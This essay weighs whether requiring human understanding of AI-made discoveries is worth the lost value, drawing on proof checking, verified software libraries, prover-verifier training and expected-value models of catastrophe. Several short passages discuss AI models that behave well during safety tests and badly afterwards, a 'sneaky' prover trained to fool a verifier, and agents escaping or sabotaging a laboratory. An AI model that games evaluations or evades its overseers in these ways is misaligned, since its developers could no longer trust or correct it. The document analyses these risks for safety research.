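Designed proteins are cheap to test but take a long time to turn into useful medicines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes new proteins that its general-purpose models designed through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein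 designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

A success rate of 11% is enough for a laboratory that can test designs in batches. If each design independently has that chance of binding, a batch of 26 has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.95) and would yield about three on average. Biologists who tested first would then have about three proteins to study instead of 26, and would not waste time finding convincing reasons why the failures should have worked.

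A protein that binds its target still has to be tested in animals and then in people, which often takes most of a decade. A few months spent studying how it works add little to that, and nothing if the work is done during the trials. Diagnosis would lose more, because a patient can benefit from an answer without waiting for a trial. In one of the physician trials, doctors who used GPT-4 gained only an eighth of its advantage over doctors working without it.

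Drug development would lose little overall. The main exception is medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, such as metformin. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s and have prescribed lithium for psychiatric illness since the middle of the 20th century, although scientists still argue about how both work. Like aspirin, such drugs would have reached patients generations later if people had been required to understand them first.

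The size of this loss depends on how deep an explanation has to go. Doctors know that metformin lowers blood sugar largely by reducing how much sugar the liver releases. The drug met the requirement long ago if that counts as knowing why it works, but it may still not meet it if doctors also have to know which molecules in the liver it acts on and how.

How AI finds a drug will also matter. Someone who asks a model for a protein that blocks a particular receptor knows from the start how the drug is supposed to work. Someone who asks it to search patients' records for combinations of existing drugs associated with longer survival may get a useful answer without an explanation of how the drugs work together. Requiring human understanding would do little harm in the first case but could block the treatment entirely in the second.

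### Forecasts, materials and observations

Weather forecasting would lose nearly everything that unexplained AI adds. A forecast for tomorrow is no longer useful by the time anyone could study the reasons behind it, and forecasters can compare predictions with the actual weather at thousands of places every day. They could still use simulations based on known physics, so they would lose only the improvement in accuracy and speed. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, credits AI's success in short-term forecasting to more than 50 years of work on such simulators and on ways to combine them with sensor data.

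Checking forecasts against each day's weather is a weaker test for extreme events. A network could predict ordinary days well for ten years and still fail on a flood unlike any in its training data. Knowing why the network predicts that a storm will weaken would help a forecaster decide whether to cancel an evacuation. A country might therefore use unexplained forecasts for farmers and airlines but require a physical explanation before relaxing a flood warning.

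New materials can also be useful without an explanation. Engineers make wire from ceramic superconductors discovered in 1986, although physicists still don't agree on why these materials conduct electricity without resistance at such high temperatures. Laboratories have started to automate the search for new materials. Malone describes the A-Lab, where AI chose recipes and robots carried them out. The lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days and reported 41 new materials, though other chemists have disputed whether they were new.

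At about 21 experiments a day, three chemists could keep up if it took one of them an hour to work out why the AI had chosen each recipe. Requiring human understanding would then cost three salaries. A network of laboratories running 100 times as many experiments would need 300 chemists. The requirement would not delay the factory, which takes years to build, if people studied the material in the meantime.

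A strict requirement for human understanding could cause large losses even in a field like astronomy, which spends most of its time waiting for data. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) argue in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that discoveries in the field depend mainly on how fast people can collect observations. An unexplained theory cannot make a telescope gather light faster, but AI can sometimes get more out of the same observations. The physicists who searched for the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, used machine learning to separate rare signals from common ones. Malone cites a review that found they would otherwise have needed 15% to 125% more data for the same sensitivity. At a constant rate of collisions, the accelerator would have had to run for up to 2.25 times as long.

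Standards of understanding can also change. Ting and colleagues recall that some astronomers once dismissed computer simulations as not being "real" theory, because only pen-and-paper solutions seemed to give understanding. Most now accept simulations as long as people know when to trust them. If scientists come to see AI models the same way, fewer results will fail the requirement, but the requirement will also be closer to the checking rule.

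### Pure mathematics

Requiring human understanding would slow mathematics more than any other science, because proof checkers can verify a proof that no person understands, and mathematics has almost no other delays. However, few of the theorems have immediate practical uses.

The delay varies widely between proofs. The 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take years to digest. Another of OpenAI's results concerns the minimum number of colors needed to color a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians had known since 2018 that the answer was at least 5. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected the proof that it is at least 6 to consist of a clever search for a bigger arrangement of points, like the one behind the earlier record. The proof instead shows that if five colors were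 enough, there would also be a five-color coloring that is well-behaved in a certain technical sense, and then shows that no such coloring exists.

Gasarch could explain this outline and what was new about it 18 days after the date on the paper. An outline gives other mathematicians an idea to try on their own problems, even though it leaves out part of the argument. The understanding requirement would delay mathematics by weeks if most AI proofs contain a short idea like this, but it would take away nearly all the speed that AI could provide if most resemble the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

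### Policy and strategy

Governments make relatively few major decisions and have to defend them in public. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sets interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, so its officials have weeks to study a model's findings. American courts can overturn an agency's rule if the agency does not give adequate reasons for it. An unexplained recommendation would therefore be hard to use even without a requirement that people understand it first.

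Policies are also hard to test. A government can't run the same decade twice to see whether a different trade policy would have worked better. Ting and colleagues use a distinction from Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making. Some problems have clear goals and agreed signs of success, while people have to define others first. Many policy problems are of the second kind. People who disagree about whether a city should have cheaper housing or more parkland can't settle the question by testing a plan.

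This lack of tests makes the loss small, but it also makes the human-understanding requirement less protective. An AI could give officials a persuasive but wrong explanation, and no quick result would expose the mistake.

Governments must make some decisions quickly. A central bank facing a run on several banks, or an army under missile attack, may have only hours or minutes. A government that waits to understand its options could also lose to a rival that doesn't wait. The best strategy might even be one that people can't understand, as sometimes happens in chess. But chess players learn within hours whether an unexplained plan works, while a government might not know for decades.

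### Duraisamy's estimates and the ranking

In 2025, Duraisamy, an engineer who studies turbulence, roughly estimated how much AI could speed up different fields. He divided the obstacles to progress into insight, routine labor, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two. If they make up a fraction f of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1/(1 − f), even with perfect AI. He put f at perhaps 90% in pure mathematics, for a tenfold speed-up, and perhaps 30% in commercial aviation, for a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Aircraft makers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. He gave no figures for drugs or materials, but expected testing and production to take years after AI had produced a design.

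The fraction f is also the largest share of the attainable speed that the understanding requirement can remove, 90% in mathematics and 30% in aviation. If studying an AI's ideas took longer than doing the work without AI, people would go back to working without it. The actual loss depends on h, the time spent on understanding as a share of the original project time. With h = 0.05 in both fields, the loss is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, in mathematics and 0.05/0.75, or 7%, in aviation.

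Duraisamy chose the fractions for illustration, and the figure for mathematics already looks low. He assumed a person would stay involved, and he wrote before OpenAI released work on hundreds of problems at once. If AI could make mathematics 50 times as fast, the ceiling would be 98%.

He also expects AI to take over the tasks where success is clear and easy to measure, as in chess and Go, because developers can train it on them most readily. If so, AI will tend to be strongest in the fields where people can most easily check its results without understanding them. Those fields would then lose the most from the requirement, even though they have the least need of it to catch errors.

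The table applies the four tests under a strict reading of the requirement. It orders fields roughly by the share of AI's practical value each would lose, so a field near the bottom could still lose more money than one near the top. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has measured h in most of these fields.

| Field | Likely loss | Main reason | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
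| Robotics and fast control | Very high | People cannot explain learned skills that work in fractions of a second | Exempting skills, or designing controllers that people understand |
| Weather forecasting | Very high, compared with what AI adds to physical simulations | Forecasts expire within days and are easy to check | Networks whose reasoning forecasters can read |
| Pure mathematics | High in speed, low in practical value | Software checks proofs quickly and little else causes delay | Short ideas behind long proofs, or a high value placed on understanding |
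| Software and security | High | AI produces code and finds flaws faster than people can study them | Better automatic checks, which would raise the loss, or clearer reports, which would lower it |
| Algorithms | High for usable methods, but small for the 2026 results | Programmers can test a method without knowing why it works | A discovery that speeds up everyday computing |
| Materials | Moderate | Laboratories can measure a material's properties, but factories take years | Much larger automated laboratories, or faster production |
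| Proteins and drugs | Low for drugs with a known target, near total for those nobody can explain | Trials take longer than study, but some mechanisms stay unknown for decades | Shorter trials, or a rule about how deep an explanation must go |
| Astronomy and aviation | Low to moderate | Observations, prototypes and safety tests set the pace | AI that gets much more out of existing data |
| Routine work | Low, but nearly total under microscope AI | Most of the work applies rules that people already know | Counting learned skills as discoveries |
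| Policy and strategy | Low | Decisions are few, hard to test and need public reasons | Emergencies, or rivals that act without waiting |

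## Understanding, checking or letting the system act

Mathematicians, programmers and weather forecasters would lose a lot under the understanding requirement, partly because they can test results quickly. The checking rule would let them use any result that passes a reliable test. The remaining option is to let AI systems use their own discoveries directly.

| Rule | What people keep | What can still go wrong |
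|---|---|---|
| Understanding requirement | Discoveries that people can grasp, after the time they need to study them | People believe a wrong explanation, or use a discovery to do harm |
| Checking rule | Discoveries and learned skills that pass a reliable test, after the time the test takes | The test misses the harm, or confirms something other than what people wanted |
| Letting the system act | Nearly everything, including the work itself | The system does damage before anyone notices, or pursues an aim that nobody intended |

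The choice of rule affects how soon people notice a mistake. Suppose a hospital's risk model works well until the hospital buys new mammogram machines. A radiologist who knows the model relies on fine differences in brightness may expect trouble as soon as the machines arrive. A hospital that only tests the model's accuracy will discover the problem at the next test. If the software also books follow-up MRIs, it could send hundreds of women for unnecessary scans before then.

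### How checking recovers value

A proof checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an author nobody trusts. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. People only have to trust the checker, which is a small program.

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and verifying it took months. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version of the proof that Claude wrote for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. This version contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement of the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person who wants to use the theorem can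 read that line and rely on Lean to check the proof.

Randomized trials provide a similar check in medicine, though a less conclusive one. Researchers could randomly divide women with high AI risk scores into two groups and offer MRIs to only one group. Since chance alone decides who is offered a scan, a large enough difference in later health is probably due to the scans, whether or not anyone can explain the scores. But the trial could be slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of advanced cancer from 1% to 0.7%, researchers would need about 15,000 women in each group and several years.

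Trials can also expose a false explanation. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger and that certain drugs suppressed them, so they expected the drugs to save lives. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. The checking rule would have stopped doctors from prescribing the drugs, but the understanding requirement would have let them continue because they could explain exactly why the drugs should work.

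Software has been moving toward the checking rule for some time. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, observes that people already accept a program as something that runs, even when nobody can explain how it works, as with a neural network that recognizes cats. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes engineers' new interest in verification partly to AI agents, which write programs that engineers don't fully understand.

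### The 123 verified libraries

The largest demonstration so far is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

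The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test already defines failure, so the team could convert it into a precise claim that the program never fails on any input up to 64 MB. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. Claude then had to prove each claim.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. One program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

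People have to understand the claims but not those 180 million lines, which would take one engineer almost 500 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. The same kind of claim covers every library. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the general approach, in which people write a program that generates specifications for a whole class of tasks, so the human effort stays the same however many tasks AI completes. The company reports that this made one project, which translated material from Rocq into Lean, 350 times faster than verifying it manually.

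In the first accounting example, people understood half of AI's findings and delay reduced the value of those by a fifth, so they kept 40% of the value of AI's knowledge. If reliable tests existed for 80% of the findings and testing reduced their value by only a tenth, the checking rule would keep 72%. It would also allow the use of many learned skills, such as a robot's grip, once the robot had passed enough trials. However, a strict checking rule could keep less value than the understanding requirement in areas such as economic policy, where people can follow an argument but have no reliable way to test it.

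### What somebody still has to understand

People who use a checked result without knowing why it holds still need to know what the check established. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October project's proofs cover 239 specified ways into the libraries, not every way a program might use them, and that they assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. If that model contains an error, a valid proof might not apply to a real computer.

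Other teams are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. In November, Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). However, the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

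A proof can also establish much less than people assume. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a method and prompt from an earlier paper to have Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification of what the program should do, and 94.7% included no condition on the program's output. For most of the accepted programs, the verifier had confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that its answers were right.

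The 1.9% figure partly reflects the prompt, whose example had no such condition either. A program can also state a meaningful condition without referring to a separate specification. But even when a proof has this link, the program can be wrong. The researchers' own system rejects any proof without the link, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of tasks. The specification can be too weak, for example. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies the specification but is wrong.

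Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with both tasks. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) agrees that proofs need no outside review but definitions and models do. Keles would like people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

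The checking rule saves the most human attention when a claim is much shorter than its proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. It might save less for a tax program, because a complete specification could be as long as the tax code, and somebody would have to understand all of it.

### Goals without a reliable test

Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat. They can still test parts of the goal, such as whether the seat fits people of different heights, even though no single test can establish that the seat is good.

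AI developers face the same limit in training. The standard method for teaching models to reason rewards answers that software can mark as correct, so it works only for tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming (*Escaping the Verifier*, 2025).

A good test also covers only what it measures. A proof that a program cannot crash, for example, would not reveal that it pays every invoice twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs. The program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, which rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

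Medical trials have similar gaps. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. A doctor who knows how the drug works might expect the reaction and watch for it. This safety advantage of understanding matters most for rare or delayed harms.

Tests are least reliable when the AI has a reason to pass them without doing what people want. A model that has learned how its developers test for dangerous behavior could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. A proof checker avoids most of this problem because an invalid proof fails whatever its author intended. A month of good behavior in a simulated office is much weaker evidence about an agent that can detect the simulation.

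### The price of answers that people can check

Developers can train models to give answers that are easier to check, but this may make the answers less accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right from wrong.

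The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.
3. The verifier trained again on a mix that included the new solutions, and the next round began.

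As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and people found the helpful solutions easier to judge. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct, but they were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracy as about 60%, compared with 80%. This loss is known as the "legibility tax."

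The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. If this pattern holds for more capable systems, a verifier large enough to train an extremely capable prover might be too advanced to stand in for a person.

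Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating finding an answer from justifying it. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. One model, the solver, learned only to get the right answer, and another learned to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right for 56.9%. Their version of the older method got 22.3% right.

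This suggests the tax may come from asking one model to do both jobs. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the rewritten solutions. They also note that the older method may have done badly in their experiment because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. When Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made a model's shortened reasoning more readable in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the model kept its accuracy but used more text.

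A solution can be checkable without showing how the model found the answer. For a school problem this hardly matters, because a reader who follows the steps knows why the answer is right. For long proofs, *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that software could look for shorter equivalents by naming recurring patterns. Some proofs may have no version short enough to help a reader understand them.

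### When the remaining loss is worth bearing

Checking can recover much of the value lost by requiring human understanding, but it leaves some risks that understanding would reduce. Whether the extra safety from understanding is worth the lost value depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would destroy.

Let V be AI's near-term benefits without the requirement, R the retained share, and F the later value that a catastrophe would destroy. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if people let AI systems act, and q the probability under the requirement. Assume that a catastrophe destroys both the near-term benefits and F. The requirement then has the higher expected value when

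(1 − q)(R·V + F) > (1 − p)(V + F).

Solving for p gives

p > q + (1 − q)(1 − R)·V/(V + F).

Suppose the requirement removes all risk (q = 0) and keeps 40% of the benefits (R = 0.4). If F = 0, the requirement is worthwhile only if acting systems have more than a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. If F = 9V, the threshold falls to 6%, because the lost benefits are a small part of what is at stake. Keeping a smaller share of the benefits raises the threshold. With F = 9V, the threshold is 8.4% at R = 0.16 and 3.5% at R = 0.65, two values of R from the accounting examples.

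The same calculation can compare all three rules. The last three columns give expected values in units of V. The shares and risks are invented.

| Choice | Share kept | Risk | F = 0 | F = 9V | F = 99V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let systems act | 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 9.00 | 90.0 |
| Check | 70% | 4% | 0.67 | 9.31 | 95.7 |
| Understand | 40% | 1% | 0.40 | 9.31 | 98.4 |
| Use none of AI's discoveries | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.00 | 99.0 |

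Letting systems act is best if only the near-term benefits are at stake. At F = 9V, checking and understanding are practically tied, so a slightly better test or explanation could make either one the better choice. At F = 99V, understanding is better than checking, but using none of AI's discoveries is better than both.

That last result is a problem for anyone who defends the requirement by pointing to an enormous future, because if F is large enough, even a 1% risk looks too high. They can answer that the future is not safe without AI either. The bottom figure in the last column would fall to 97.0, and understanding would be best, if doing without AI's discoveries left a 2% chance of another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, that understood discoveries would have prevented.

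The size of F is partly a moral question. Someone who counts only people alive today might set F at a few times V, while someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the next million years would set it vastly higher. With F that large, the decision would depend almost entirely on whether the requirement lowers the risk at all. Nobody can measure p and q directly, so the calculation is most useful for showing what a person has to believe to prefer one rule over another.

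### The risk that remains under the requirement

The requirement cannot bring q to zero. People can understand a discovery perfectly and use it to make a weapon. They can also believe a persuasive but false explanation, as the cardiologists did even though no AI was involved. With R = 0.4 and F = 9V, increasing q from zero to 5% raises the threshold for p from 6% to 10.7%.

A larger problem is that a laboratory could follow the requirement and still run powerful agents on its own computers. If the main danger is that such agents escape or sabotage the laboratory's work, q could be almost as high as p, and the laboratory would give up most of the benefits for very little safety. Microscope AI would reduce this danger, as long as the predictor has not developed goals of its own. But its R is lower because it also rules out using agents for routine work.

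### The human cost of delay

People die while they wait for discoveries. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If medicines found by AI could prevent one death in 20, a five-year delay would lead to about 15 million deaths that could have been prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. On these figures, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of such a catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile.

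Counting years of life instead of lives would lower both figures, because many of the people a new medicine saves are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. The requirement might also delay most drugs by much less than five years, since people could study a drug during its trials.

V and R already include these deaths if they measure AI's benefits properly, so adding them separately would count them twice. But totals don't show who a delay would harm. A patient with an untreatable cancer has little to gain from a lower risk of catastrophe 20 years from now and may die because of a short delay. A healthy ten-year-old has much more reason to accept the delay. The delay is also almost certain to harm somebody, while the catastrophe may never happen.

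### Temporary and permanent requirements

A temporary requirement gives up less. Suppose AI's near-term benefits would arrive evenly over 30 years and the requirement applies only for the first ten. It would lose 60% of a third of the benefits, or 20%, so R is 0.8 instead of 0.4. With q = 0 and F = 9V, the threshold for p would fall from 6% to 2% if ending the requirement brought no risk. The loss would be even smaller if slow institutions and other bottlenecks kept AI's early gains small, as in the more cautious growth models.

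But ending the requirement does bring risk, because people then let the systems act. Let p′ be the probability of catastrophe from that point on. If a later catastrophe also destroys everything in the calculation, the temporary requirement is worthwhile when

(1 − q)(1 − p′)(R·V + F) > (1 − p)(V + F).

With p = 10%, q = 0, R = 0.8 and F = 9V, waiting is better only if p′ is below about 8.2%. Ten years would therefore have to make it noticeably safer to let systems act, for example through better interpretability or ways to detect an agent that is hiding its aims. If the systems were just as dangerous after the ten years, people would have lost a fifth of the near-term benefits and only postponed the risk.

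### Competition and lead time

All these comparisons assume that somebody can choose the rule for everyone, but a developer that follows the understanding requirement may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose three developers contribute equally to AI's benefits and to a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one adopts the requirement and removes its share of the risk, the total risk falls to about 7%. With R = 0.4 for that developer and F = 9V, the world's expected value rises from 9.0V to about 9.1V. But that developer bears the whole loss and shares the safety with everyone. If its customers move to the other two, the risk may hardly fall.

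According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah largely agreed that agents would be more competitive than microscopes by default, but he saw two ways people might use microscopes anyway. Machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding their models more than achieving the highest scores. Or, if interpretability tools were very good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest, that coalition might be able to use only microscopes for quite some time.

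How long the coalition stays ahead depends on the size of its lead and how much the rule slows it down. If it is L years ahead and advances at a fraction s of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) years. At s = 0.4, a two-year lead would last about 3.3 years and a six-month lead would last ten months. If the checking rule let the coalition advance at 80% of its rival's pace, a two-year lead would last ten years. Rivals could catch up sooner by copying the coalition's published discoveries.

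An agreement between developers or governments could make a lead unnecessary, and the checking rule would be easier to write into such an agreement than a rule requiring understanding. An inspector can rerun a proof checker or ask for the results of a trial, but would find it much harder to establish that a company's staff understood a discovery before using it. Inspectors would still need to know whether the company had secretly used other discoveries.

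Hubinger's account of Olah's views suggests that the coalition might use the extra time to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Making agents safe would lower p′. A decisive strategic advantage would prevent rivals from forcing the coalition to abandon microscopes, but everyone else would then depend on the coalition's restraint, and q would have to include the chance that it abused its power.
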